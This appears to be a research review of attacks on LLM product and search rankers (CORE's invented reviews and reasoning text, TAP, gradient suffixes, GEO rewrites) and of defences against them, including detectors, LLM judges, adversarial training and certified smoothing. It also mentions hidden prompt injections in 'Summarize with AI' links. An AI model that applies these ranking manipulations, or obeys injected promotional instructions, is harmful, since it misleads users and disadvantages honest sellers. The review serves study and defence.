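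Input order can determine which of two strong attacks succeeds. In another test, three products competed, each with a different kind of added text. On GPT-4o, with the reasoning text first in the input and the review second, the reasoning text won 64% of the time and the review 30%. When the two were swapped, the review won 75% of the time and the reasoning text 19.5%. The meaningless string was third in both cases and rarely won.

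#### Was CORE much better than earlier attacks?

Jin, Zeng and colleagues also compared CORE with TAP, which reached first place only 29.5% to 34.5% of the time on home and kitchen products. But they developed TAP's texts on Llama-3.1-8B and transferred them to the larger models. TAP depends on feedback from the model it attacks, so this removed its main advantage.

The GPT-4o reviews that CORE transferred to other models are a closer comparison, and they still did about twice as well as TAP. This supports CORE's choice of text, but GPT-4o is also a much stronger writer than Llama-3.1-8B, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

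### Fifteen methods under the same conditions

Nimase and colleagues compared TAP with 14 other methods on 729 products and documents, in 83 lists of seven to ten items. The requests were simple, such as "I am looking for a blender." They tested every item in each list as the target. For each target, they had Llama-3.1-8B rank the list ten times with the input shuffled, and recorded the target's median rank.

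Besides TAP, the comparison includes a single persuasive suffix that Llama wrote without feedback and ten styles of rewriting by GPT-4o-mini. "Content Improvement" combines several styles, "Authoritative" makes the text sound more expert, and "LLM Guidance" puts a summary for AI readers at the start.

The other three methods are white-box attacks that use gradients to choose a suffix token by token:

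- STS comes from Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*. It starts with a row of asterisks and replaces them with tokens that make the model more likely to name the target first.
- *StealthRank* (2025) describes an attack of the same name that also tries to keep the suffix fluent and free of obvious promotional words.
- RAF comes from Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* It builds the suffix from left to right, and gives readability more weight where the model is confident about which token should come next.

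All three make the desired answer more probable. RAF, for example, minimises

*L* = −(1/*m*) Σ ln *p*(*y*ᵢ | prompt, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

where *y*₁ to *y*ₘ are the tokens of the target's name. It adds a similar term for readability.

The table shows the average gain for each method and the share of all targets that an edit moved into first place. It leaves out the four rewriting styles that had little effect.

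| Method | Information used | Gain | Moved to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Ranker's answers | 0.179 | 24% |
| Content Improvement | None | 0.125 | 22% |
| Quotations | None | 0.105 | 15% |
| Citations | None | 0.098 | 12% |
| Statistics | None | 0.090 | 10% |
| Authoritative | None | 0.083 | 9% |
| LLM Guidance | None | 0.079 | 15% |
| One persuasive suffix | None | 0.053 | 7% |
| StealthRank | Ranker's weights | 0.031 | 10% |
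| RAF | Ranker's weights | 0.026 | 6% |
| STS (30 targets only) | Ranker's weights | 0.013 | 0% |

In a list of ten, TAP gained about 1.6 places on average and Content Improvement about 1.1. These gains look small partly because many targets had little room to rise. The average item starts in the middle of the list, so even an attack that put every target first would raise them by an average of only about half the length of the list.

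Feedback made a large difference. TAP, which uses feedback, gained more than three times as much as the single persuasive suffix, even though both used the same writer model. A larger writer model helped less, as replacing Llama with a 14-billion-parameter model left TAP's gain almost unchanged, at 0.177.

A seller without feedback could still get about 70% of TAP's gain from one Content Improvement rewrite. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant after Nimase and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

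They class the ten rewriting styles as "white-hat", a term for legitimate optimisation, but they didn't check whether the rewrites were accurate. GPT-4o-mini seems to have worked only from the existing descriptions, so it may have invented some of the statistics and quotations. No human judged whether the products deserved their new ranks.

The results also varied widely between datasets. TAP gained 0.32 on the largest product collection and moved 49% of its targets to first place. On the 30 products that came with STS, it gained 0.05 and moved none to first.

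### Do the gains carry over to other rankers?

Nimase and colleagues tried the same edited texts on three other LLM rankers and a cross-encoder, a neural model that processes the request and one item together and returns a relevance score. PRADA and IDEM, the search attacks described earlier, targeted cross-encoders.

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
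| TAP | 0.160 | 0.187 | 0.096 | 0.129 |
| Content Improvement | 0.104 | 0.279 | 0.082 | 0.122 |
| Quotations | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.071 | −0.103 |
| Citations | 0.144 | 0.172 | 0.070 | 0.004 |
| Statistics | 0.106 | 0.149 | 0.048 | −0.029 |
| LLM Guidance | 0.085 | 0.146 | 0.079 | 0.288 |
| One persuasive suffix | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.135 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.034 | 0.115 |
| RAF | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.046 |

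The methods that worked on one LLM ranker mostly worked on the others. When the methods were ordered by effectiveness on each ranker, the correlation between any two rankers was 0.84 to 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. The size of the gain was much less consistent. The gain from Content Improvement was more than three times as large on Mistral as on GPT-4o-mini, the hardest ranker to influence.

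TAP's lead also shrank when its suffixes came from searches on Llama, without feedback from the ranker under attack. Content Improvement clearly beat TAP on Mistral, and the two methods were statistically tied on GPT-4o-mini.

Different edits worked best on the cross-encoder, and its ordering of the methods correlated at only 0.17 to 0.59 with the LLM rankers' orderings. Quotations raised the target's rank on every LLM ranker but lowered it on the cross-encoder. LLM Guidance did best on the cross-encoder, probably because its opening summary repeats the type of product in the request. This fits the earlier search experiments, where pasting the query into a passage was very effective.

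If a listing has to pass through a neural ranking model before it reaches a chat model, the seller can't assume that the same edit will help with both. But TAP, Content Improvement, LLM Guidance and the single persuasive suffix moved targets up the rankings with both kinds of model.

### Why are CORE's results so much higher?

CORE moved its target to first place in 80.3% of trials. In the GEO-Bench tests, 32% of targets were first after TAP's edits, including most of the 9% that were already first. The two experiments differ in nearly every respect:

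| | CORE | GEO-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Tenth item in the input | Every item in turn |
| Input order | Amazon's search order | Ten random orders |
| Main measure | Share reaching a given place | Average share of the possible climb |
| Feedback under the tested prompt | Yes, for the reasoning and review versions | TAP only |
| Main rankers | Four large commercial models | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Writer | The model under attack | Llama-3.1-8B or GPT-4o-mini |

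The starting position and the measure exaggerate the gap between the main figures. A product that climbs from tenth to first has a normalised gain of 1. All of CORE's targets started low enough to gain roughly that much, but the average target in GEO-Bench could gain only about 0.5.

The fixed product order may help explain why CORE's targets reached first place more often. CORE could adjust its text to one arrangement, while a text in GEO-Bench had to work across ten. Starting last doesn't explain the difference. If models penalise late positions, as Jin, Zeng and colleagues assume, starting last should make first place harder to reach.

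CORE's results with meaningless strings also suggest that the fixed order matters. The strings lifted the last product to first place about a third of the time, and STS did about as well in the same test. But Xing and colleagues shuffled the products, so a target's expected average rank in a list of ten would be 5.5 if edits had no effect. STS's targets averaged worse than that in all 12 combinations of ranker and product category, and StealthRank's targets did in seven.

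If a model mostly copies the input order, perhaps almost anything that makes a product stand out will move it. Adding neutral text of the same length to the tenth product would test this, but Jin, Zeng and colleagues don't report such a test.

CORE also had much stronger writers and different rankers. GEO-Bench found little benefit from moderately larger writers, but it didn't test one as capable as Claude 4. Neither experiment changed one factor at a time, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from each factor.

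#### The same texts with a different test

Nimase and colleagues showed how much the test can affect the results by scoring the same StealthRank texts twice, first with the evaluation program released with StealthRank and then with their own procedure. Llama-3.1-8B was the ranker both times.

| Dataset | Targets | Gain with StealthRank's program | Gain with the shared procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
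| Ragroll | 399 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| RewriteToRank | 200 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| C-SEO Bench | 60 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| LLM Rank Optimizer | 40 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| STSData | 30 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| All five, counted equally | 729 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The average gain fell by four-fifths, although the texts and the model stayed the same. The released program used different wording for the request, a different product layout and a chat format designed for an older version of Llama. The shared procedure also took the median over ten input orders. Nimase and colleagues didn't test these changes separately.

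The earlier tests of StealthRank and STS always put the target product last in the input, which Xing and colleagues identify as another likely problem. A large gain in those tests may depend partly on that starting position.

### Does more access make an attack stronger?

Nimase and colleagues conclude that more access doesn't make an attack stronger when the attacker doesn't know the ranker's prompt. The weakest attacks in their comparison used the model's weights, while rewrites that used no information about the ranker did better.

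This result is useful for judging attacks that have to work under an unfamiliar prompt, but it isn't a fair test of whether access to the weights helps in general. STS, StealthRank and RAF tuned their suffixes under their own prompts, and Nimase and colleagues then tested them under another. TAP lacked the weights, but it received feedback under the prompt used in the final test, and the gradient attacks didn't.

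An attacker with the weights could also run TAP, so having them is no disadvantage in itself.

Knowing the prompt appears to matter a great deal for RAF. When Xing and colleagues tuned and tested it in their own setup on Llama-3.1-8B, its targets had an average rank of 3.69 over shuffled lists from STSData, a normalised gain of about 0.20 over the expected 5.5. In GEO-Bench, with the same dataset and ranker but an unfamiliar prompt, RAF gained 0.02 and TAP 0.05. The comparison is rough because Xing and colleagues assumed the starting average of 5.5 without measuring it, and other settings differed.

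RAF's rank in the GEO-Bench results also depends on how Nimase and colleagues combined the datasets. Their main average gives each of the five datasets equal weight. If every target counts equally, RAF's gain rises from 0.026 to 0.097, because RAF did well on the largest dataset. That puts it above the single persuasive suffix and LLM Guidance, but below TAP and the other five effective rewrites.

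A direct test would be to tune a gradient attack under the ranker's actual prompt and compare it with TAP. Nimase and colleagues recommend this test but didn't run it.

Most sellers would have to tune a suffix on an open model and hope that it transfers. Xing and colleagues tried this with cameras, using suffixes tuned on Llama-3.1-8B. With RAF, the promoted camera's average rank was 3.37 on Llama and between 3.32 and 3.92 on three other small open models. On GPT-5.1, a much larger commercial model from late 2025, the average rank was 5.76 with RAF and 5.95 with StealthRank, neither better than the 5.5 expected without any edit.

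## Which defences reduce the effect, and at what cost?

Some defences remove most of an attack's gain, but usually only against the kind of edit they were built to stop. For example, spelling correction undoes typos but leaves most synonym swaps in place. Defences can also harm honest sellers and publishers by altering or demoting their text, and they can make the results slightly worse for users.

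A defence may also face an adaptive attacker, who knows about it and looks for edits that get past it. Nimase and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken detectors in other settings. Most of the experiments below used attacks written without the defence in mind, so the defences will probably protect a platform less once sellers learn how they work.

### Correcting or shortening the text

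Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to correct grammar, spelling and word-substitution errors in attacked product titles, then gave the corrected titles to RecFormer. These are the exposure rates for beauty products, which started at 0.46%:

| Attack | After the attack | After correction | Share of the gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (typos) | 2.13% | 0.59% | 92% |
| PuncAttack (punctuation) | 1.65% | 0.60% | 88% |
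| TextFooler (synonyms) | 2.84% | 2.01% | 35% |
| BERT-Attack (words that fit the context) | 2.71% | 2.04% | 29% |

On sports goods, correction removed only about 3% of TextFooler's gain.

Typos are easier to undo than synonym swaps because they usually produce a string that isn't a word, and often only one real word is close to it. "Perfcet" is almost certainly "perfect". A synonym is spelled correctly, so nothing in "Healthy Hair Nourishment Cleansing Conditioner" shows that the title used to contain "Nutrition". Even if a program flagged a possible swap, there would be several plausible originals to choose from.

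Using GPT-3.5 to correct titles barely changed the recommender's overall accuracy. But the test measured how well it repaired attacked titles, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3.5 would damage a legitimate one, such as a brand name with a deliberate misspelling. The attacks also searched for edits that worked on the undefended recommender, whereas an adaptive attacker could run every trial title through GPT-3.5 first and keep only the edits that survive correction.

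In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested two blunter defences against CORE, the attack that adds arguments or invented reviews to a listing. One paraphrased every description in neutral language, and the other cut each one to 500 characters. Without a defence, the attacked product reached the top three in 48.7% of 240 trials. Paraphrasing reduced this to 7.9% and shortening to 5.0%.

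Shortening works because CORE puts its text after the original description, so a seller who knew about the limit could put that text first instead. The median honest text in the study had 1,240 characters, so the limit also removes more than half of a typical description.

Both methods changed the order of honest products. Paraphrasing pushed 43 of 1,078 honest listings (4.0%) out of the top three, and shortening pushed out 48 (4.5%). The 120 rankings have only 360 top-three places, so if each ranking counts once, paraphrasing removed honest listings from about one in eight of those places.

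### Spotting replaced words

A detector looks for signs of an attack instead of changing every text. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, built one for text classifiers using ELECTRA, an existing language model. In ELECTRA's training, one network replaces some of the words in ordinary sentences with plausible alternatives, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to identify the replacements. This is close to the task of finding TextFooler's synonyms, so RTD-Guard uses the discriminator without further training:

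1. The discriminator estimates how likely each token is to be a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard covers the five most suspicious tokens with blank markers.
3. The victim classifier processes the submitted text and the masked version.
4. If its confidence in the first label changes by more than about 0.3, RTD-Guard flags the text.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" in a technology story to "hoax battalion leiter". The classifier's label changed from technology, with 97% confidence, to world news, with 54%. When RTD-Guard masked the suspicious tokens, the label returned to technology, with 96% confidence.

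Some older detectors mask the words that matter most to the classifier's answer. In an honest text, those words carry much of the meaning, so hiding them can cause a false alarm. Masking the most unusual words instead is less likely to do so, because in an honest text they are often names or rare terms, which seldom determine the label.

Zhu and colleagues tested defences against four word-swap attacks on three datasets. With a threshold that flagged 10% of unaltered texts, RTD-Guard detected 96.3% to 100% of the attacks. A perplexity filter detected 14% to 70%. RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds to process 2,444 news items, compared with 8.9 seconds for the classifier alone. This is roughly four times as long, but adds only about a hundredth of a second per text.

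A 10% false-positive rate would be too high for many services. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming texts are attacks. RTD-Guard would flag about 98 of the attacks and 990 legitimate texts, so about nine out of ten flags would be wrong.

Zhu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the detector. ELECTRA is public, so an attacker could discard any synonym that its discriminator flags. Changing more words than RTD-Guard can mask looks less promising. TextFooler changed an average of about 13 words per IMDB review in its original tests, and RTD-Guard still caught 98.5% of its IMDB attacks.

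The experiments covered only word swaps. A fluent paraphrase or an added sentence may contain no word that looks like a replacement, so there is little reason to expect the same detection rates for those attacks.

### Filtering promotional text

Attacks on LLM rankers usually add or rewrite whole sentences. In GEO-Bench, Nimase and colleagues tested three filters against them.

The first defence was a perplexity filter, which mostly catches the weakest attacks. STS, StealthRank and RAF, the gradient attacks that hardly improved a product's rank, multiplied the perplexity of descriptions by 1.6 to 9 on average. The effective methods made descriptions more predictable. Content Improvement, which combines several other rewriting styles, cut perplexity to 43% of its original value.

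The second filter looked for 24 words and 54 phrases, such as "best" and "top choice". The third was an LLM judge, the language model Qwen2.5-14B, which assessed whether a description contained content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. Its score was the probability it gave to the answer "Yes".

In the table, separation is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen edited description higher than a randomly chosen original, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The next column gives the share of edits the judge flagged when its threshold flagged 6% of originals. The last three columns give the normalised rank gain, counting a flagged edit as no gain.

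| Method | Separation | Edits flagged | Gain without a filter | Gain after the judge | Gain after the keyword filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, Llama writer | 0.95 | 60% | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 |
| TAP, Qwen writer | 0.88 | 22% | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 |
| Content Improvement | 0.91 | 31% | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Quotations | 0.98 | 76% | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| Statistics | 0.96 | 74% | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.071 |
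| Authoritative | 0.72 | 10% | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 |
| LLM Guidance | 0.83 | 18% | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.048 |

#### Why good separation isn't enough

The judge was good at telling Content Improvement's text from honest text, but Content Improvement still kept 86% of its gain. TAP, a search that revises its text after seeing the rankings, kept 77% of its gain when Qwen wrote the text.

A separation score averages over every possible threshold, including many that no platform would use. Suppose 100 edited descriptions all score about 0.5. Of 100 honest descriptions, 90 score lower and ten, which use enthusiastic language, score higher. An edited description outscores an honest one 90% of the time, so the separation score is 0.90. But to flag only six honest descriptions, a platform must set the threshold above every edited description's score, so it catches none of the edited ones.

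The flagged edits may also be the least effective. The judge flagged 31% of Content Improvement's edits but removed only 14% of its gain, because most of the flagged edits hadn't promoted their targets.

The judge was the same model that wrote TAP's Qwen texts, and it flagged far fewer of them than of TAP's Llama texts. A language model may be less likely to flag text in its own style, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

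#### Combining the filters

Using both the keyword filter and the judge helps because they catch different edits. When either one could flag a description, and together they flagged 10% of the originals, Content Improvement's gain fell to 0.015. TAP with the Qwen writer kept a gain of 0.081, a little under half of what it had without the defences.

A platform would need to set thresholds separately for each kind of listing. When Nimase and colleagues set the judge's threshold to flag 5% of unedited texts in four datasets and applied it to the fifth, STSData, the judge flagged 43% of the unedited descriptions. The keyword filter flagged 20% of the unedited texts in C-SEO Bench, which includes news and web pages where words like "first" are common.

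None of the attacks was designed to evade the judge. TAP was instructed to avoid promotional words, but 44% of the suffixes Llama wrote contained a listed word or phrase. A stronger attacker could run both filters on every draft and keep only those that pass.

### Looking for persuasion

Yu and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-4o-mini, a more specific task. It scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, social proof ("everyone is switching"), urgency, attacks on competitors, and a guided story that ends in a recommendation. The instructions list ordinary uses that should score low, such as a single safety certification or a plain star rating.

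SCI-Defense combines the scores as

*S* = max(Σ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ, *b*)

where *s*ⱼ is the score for device *j* and *w*ⱼ is its weight. If the highest of the five scores, *m*, is at least 0.65, then *b* = 0.5 + 0.6(*m* − 0.65). Otherwise *b* is zero. The system flags a listing if *S* is at least 0.55. A top score of 0.7 gives *b* = 0.53, which is too low, while 0.8 gives 0.59. One forceful device is therefore enough, and the platform can tell the seller which one caused the flag.

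The system moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking. It also checks for strings of unnatural text and for exaggerated relevance to the query, but these two simpler checks gave no extra protection against CORE.

SCI-Defense detected 89.6% of CORE's reasoning texts and 96.2% of its reviews, and flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted their target into the top three. In the smaller comparison with paraphrasing and shortening, SCI-Defense pushed only six of the 1,078 honest listings out of the top three.

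It did worse on web pages, catching 50% of the reasoning texts and 77% of the reviews. Arguments for an informational page sound less like a sales pitch.

#### Was it only detecting long texts?

CORE's attacks made listings unusually long, with a median of 4,444 characters. A rule that flagged anything over 3,437 characters caught 87% of the reasoning texts and 80% of the reviews, with about the same false-alarm rate as SCI-Defense.

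However, the judge measured more than length. It separated attacked from honest texts of equal length with a score of 0.93 to 0.95 at both the short and long ends of the range where their lengths overlapped, while length alone was close to chance.

Yu and colleagues also shortened the attacks to the length of honest descriptions. These reached the top three 17.5% to 19% of the time, down from 51% for the full attacks on the same queries. SCI-Defense reduced this only to between 15% and 19%, because the remaining text was rarely persuasive enough to cross the defence's threshold. This partly tests an adaptive attacker, but Yu and colleagues did not test one who knows the judge's full instructions, which they leave to future work.

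#### Attacks that don't argue

The judge caught all 120 texts with fake social proof and all 120 with invented authority. It caught only 0.8% of texts that listed every conceivable use for a product, and these texts improved the product's rank for 17.5% of queries.

SCI-Defense flagged none of 1,776 StealthRank texts, which contain no persuasion. GEO-Bench's judge flagged every StealthRank edit in its own tests, perhaps because it was asked about any attempt to influence a ranking. Asking the broader question also caught 74% of rewrites that added statistics, compared with 2.7% for SCI-Defense, but at a threshold that flagged five times as many honest texts.

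Paraphrasing did better than SCI-Defense against the subtler rewrites. Of the 51 rewrites that reached the top three with fabricated or inflated content, paraphrasing blocked 35 and SCI-Defense blocked 10. But paraphrasing also pushed out 30 of the 44 rewrites that had reached the top three after changes of style only, while SCI-Defense pushed out none. Yu and colleagues treat style changes as legitimate, so a platform choosing between the two defences has to either miss more inflated claims or penalise better writing.

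### Training the model to ignore rewording

Adversarial training adds attacked texts, with their correct labels, to the training data. A sentiment classifier trained on "A quaint and humorous film", labelled positive, should learn not to treat "quaint" as negative.

Training a model on attacks against itself takes more computing time, because finding attacks that work on the current model means running a search throughout training. Wu and colleagues judged this too slow for their search rankers, so they compared their own defence with training on random synonym swaps instead. Training on attacks can also make a model less accurate. For example, "quaint" may be more common in lukewarm reviews, and a model that learns to ignore such differences in wording loses useful evidence.

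For a ranker, perturbation-invariant training makes this trade-off explicit:

*L* = *L*_rank + λ*D*

*L*_rank is the usual ranking loss, and *D* measures how much the model's output changes when someone rewords a text. A larger λ makes the model less sensitive to wording. If *D* were the only goal, the model could give every document the same score, which would be stable under rewording but useless for ranking.

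#### PACT's tests on news headlines

*PACT* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to news recommenders. It rewrote headlines in the training data using sixteen combinations of language models and rewriting methods. Twelve used written instructions, such as a request for a sensational tone, and four used models trained with LANCE or ATR to promote articles. A screening step checked details such as names, events, quantities and attributions.

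Whenever an eligible article comes up in training, PACT picks one of its rewrites at random. It then adds a penalty based on

((*f*(*u*, *x*′) − *f*(*u*, *x*)) / τ)²

where *f*(*u*, *x*) is the score for user *u* and the original headline *x*, *x*′ is the rewrite, and τ is a fixed scale. The recommender also trains on readers' real clicks, so it still has to learn which articles they want. Picking one rewrite at a time keeps the training cost the same however many rewrites are available, and the finished recommender runs at its usual speed.

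The table shows the average number of places by which LANCE's rewrites raised 300 target articles in a catalogue of 42,416. Gemma models wrote all the test attacks, and no Gemma model contributed to PACT's training.

| Test | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,444 | 2,275 | 959 |
| PACT | 205 | 1,271 | 50 |
| PACT without LANCE rewrites in training | 299 | 1,354 | 128 |
| PACT, with LANCE retrained against it | 213 | 1,249 | 47 |

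PACT removed 86% of the gain on NAML and 95% on LSTUR, but only 44% on NRMS. Leaving LANCE out of the training data weakened the defence only slightly, so PACT learned something more general than how to recognise LANCE's style.

The last row reports the strongest test against an adaptive attacker for any defence described here. Chen and colleagues collected new feedback from the defended recommender and used it to train a new headline writer for LANCE, but LANCE's gains hardly changed. PACT also resisted ATR when they retrained it in the same way, and on LSTUR the target articles fell by an average of 73 places.

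However, both attacks kept their original methods and budgets. Trying many headlines for each article on the defended recommender might reveal weaknesses that these trained writers missed.

PACT had little effect on accuracy. On nDCG@10, which is higher when clicked articles are ranked near the top, NAML's score fell by 0.3%, NRMS's fell by 0.8% and LSTUR's rose by 0.5%. These figures come from data that included the 300 attacked headlines. PACT could reduce accuracy more on a site where readers care about style, because it trains the recommender to score sober and sensational headlines alike.

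#### Protecting AI search answers

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, designed GEO Defender for search engines that write an answer and cite web pages. In their setup, a ranking model picks five of ten pages, and a language model writes the answer from those five.

The defence has two parts. The first retrains the ranking model to rank both the original page and another relevant page above an optimised rewrite of the original. An extra term in the loss keeps the model from favouring either of these two honest pages over the other. The second part gives the answering model written guidance on how to judge its sources. A language model develops this guidance by comparing answers that resisted an attack with answers that relied on the rewritten page or ignored too many honest ones.

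Li and colleagues tested a defence against seven rewriting methods on five answering models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It reduced the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source from 50.3% to 6.2%. A fixed warning about manipulated sources reduced the share only to 47.0%, and a perplexity filter had almost no effect. The defence needed only 36 training examples, drawn from three of the seven methods, and it also gave substantial protection against the other four.

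Compared with answers written before any page was attacked, the use of honest pages was 87.8% without the defence and 94.1% with it. On GPT-5.5, the retrained ranking model alone cut the attack's success rate from 45.5% to 10.1%, and adding the guidance cut it to 5.0%. But the guidance made the model more cautious, lowering its use of honest pages from 98.8% to 86.7%.

The drop from 50.3% to 6.2% overstates how much manipulation the defence removed, because an engine might have cited the page even without the rewrite. An average page has a 50% chance of being among the five that reach the answering model. GEO Defender may therefore push a rewritten page below where its original text would have ranked. This could hurt honest publishers who use the same optimisation tools, since Li and colleagues distinguish an attack from ordinary optimisation by intent rather than technique.

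They also used the same set of rewritten pages to test every defence, so no attacker had a chance to adapt to GEO Defender.

### Proving that no synonym swap will work

A certified defence has a mathematical guarantee against a whole class of edits, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the researchers tried. It holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

Wu and colleagues' guarantee for search, certified top-*K* robustness, keeps lower-ranked documents out of the top *K*:

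Rank(*q*, *d*′) > *K* for every *d* outside the top *K* and every allowed *d*′

Here *d*′ is any version of document *d* made by replacing any number of its words with synonyms from a fixed list. Checking every version would be impossible for all but very short documents.

#### How smoothing gives a guarantee

CertDR defends a ranker with randomised smoothing. It makes many random versions of a document by swapping each word for one from a small set of similar words, scores every version and uses the mean in place of the ranker's original score.

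Smoothing limits what an attacker can achieve because a document and its edited copy share many random versions. If "sturdy" and "robust" each have ten possible random replacements and share nine of them, changing "sturdy" to "robust" affects only a tenth of the random versions. When relevance scores run from 0 to 1, the average score can therefore rise by at most 0.1.

For a whole document, the largest possible rise is

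*o* = 1 − *o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ

where *o*ᵢ is the smallest share of random replacements that word *i* has in common with any of its synonyms. Wu and colleagues can certify a ranking if the average score of the document in place *K* exceeds that of the document in place *K* + 1 by more than the largest *o* of any document below place *K*.

With three replaceable words and an overlap of 0.9 for each, *o* is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. If the tenth document averages 0.80 and the eleventh 0.50, the gap of 0.30 is large enough to certify the top ten. With four such words, *o* rises to 0.344 and the gap is too small. With 20, *o* is 0.88, so almost no realistic gap would be enough. Long documents therefore need very high overlaps. If certification fails, this method can't rule out an attack, but one may not exist.

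The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can score every random version. Wu and colleagues estimated each average from 1,000 versions and required at least 95% confidence.

#### What smoothing costs

Smoothing made search results worse. Wu and colleagues measured this with MRR@10, which gives a query 1 point if the first relevant document is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth. On long web documents, BERT's average was 0.443 before smoothing and 0.226 after. Training BERT on randomly altered documents raised the score to 0.364, 18% below the original.

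Smoothing also takes more computing time, since the ranker has to score many versions of each document instead of one. Both drawbacks would affect every query, even when no one was attacking the search engine.

#### Growth bounds for classifiers

Growth-bound methods, a more recent approach for classifiers, limit how much the output can change without averaging over random versions. They work with the word embeddings that the classifier receives. If *x* is the original list of numbers and *x*′ the edited one, the change in output *i* satisfies

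|*f*ᵢ(*x*′) − *f*ᵢ(*x*)| ≤ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ |*x*′ⱼ − *x*ⱼ|

Each entry *M*ᵢⱼ is an upper limit on how fast output *i* can change as input *j* changes, anywhere in the range the allowed synonyms cover. Suppose the correct label leads by 0.8 and no allowed edit can move either label's score by more than 0.3. The lead can then shrink by at most 0.6, to 0.2, so the predicted label can't change.

Training can also penalise large entries in *M*, which makes the classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input. This may improve robustness even when the limits are too loose to prove anything about a particular text. Loose limits are common in networks with many layers, because uncertainty accumulates from layer to layer.

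#### Why the guarantees don't cover paraphrases

Both kinds of guarantee need a precise description of the allowed edits, such as replacing each word with one from its list. A paraphrase can add, delete and reorder words, so the random versions of a paraphrased page may not overlap at all with those of the original. CertDR's limit on the rise in score is then 1, the score's whole range, so it guarantees nothing.

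The same is true of adding a sentence or pasting a query at the top of a page. In the search experiments, both raised documents much further than synonym swaps did. A search engine that adopted CertDR would therefore return less accurate results in exchange for a guarantee against one of the weaker attacks.

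## Do sellers and publishers do this on live platforms, and when is it manipulation?

Many companies now write text to influence AI search, and some of it has reached live chatbot answers. There is much less evidence that sellers use the automated attacks from research papers, or that rewriting a page reliably changes what ordinary users see.

### Who edits text for AI systems?

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative engine optimisation and reported that adding quotations, citations or statistics to a web page could raise its visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. Companies now sell this as a service. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines four of them: Profound, AirOps, Goodie and AthenaHQ. A typical client might be a skincare brand that wants chatbots to mention it when people ask for the best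 moisturiser.

The consultancy iiMedia put the Chinese GEO market at 34.9 billion yuan (about $5.1 billion) in 2025, up 67% in a year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*. This is one firm's estimate and depends on what counts as GEO. Microsoft treats the practice as legitimate. In *Elevating the Role of Grounding on the AI Web*, it describes GEO as a response to AI assistants and offers site owners new data on how their content appears in them.

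### Do they use automated attacks?

GEO services automate much of their work. According to Wen and colleagues, who relied on the companies' websites and blogs, a service uses a language model to generate many questions that customers might ask and to write content that answers them. It publishes this content on the client's site and on outside platforms such as Reddit. It also repeatedly asks live AI engines these questions, records which brands and pages they cite, and uses the results to plan more content.

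This process resembles TAP and CORE, which also revise text in response to a model's answers. But TAP and CORE change one item's own text, while the services spread new material across the web. Wen and colleagues describe no service that tests synonyms one word at a time or computes gradients, and there seems to be no documented case of a seller doing either on a live platform.

Some companies use prompt injection instead. Microsoft (2026) found websites with links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Wen and colleagues explain that "Summarize with AI" links carried hidden instructions to recommend particular companies. This shows that companies try to manipulate assistants, but the method has little in common with rewording a product description.

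### What the 40% figure measures

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies and traces the 40% figure to an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a query, with one of them rewritten, and measured each page's share of the answer's text, giving earlier passages more weight. Adding quotations raised the rewritten page's average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%.

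The page was always among the five that the model received, so the test doesn't show that rewriting helps a search engine find it. The researchers also didn't measure clicks or sales. They ran a smaller test with 200 examples on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, but they uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them.

### What happens when competitors do the same?

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar rewrites on more than 1,900 queries about shopping, games, books, news, debates and general web topics. It measured how much earlier a model cited a page or recommended a product after the rewrite. It found that only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant gain on GPT-4o-mini, and none did on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

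The table shows the average number of places gained by retail products. The four rewriting styles also appeared in the GEO-Bench tests.

| Change | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guidance | 0.36 | −0.32 |
| Content Improvement | 0.18 | −0.29 |
| Added quotations | 0.06 | −0.50 |
| Added statistics | −0.07 | −0.82 |
| Best position in the prompt, text unchanged | 2.77 | 1.61 |

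Moving a product to the best position in the prompt helped far more than any rewrite. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional search optimisation, which is meant to get a page retrieved near the top, still matters more than rewriting the page for the model.

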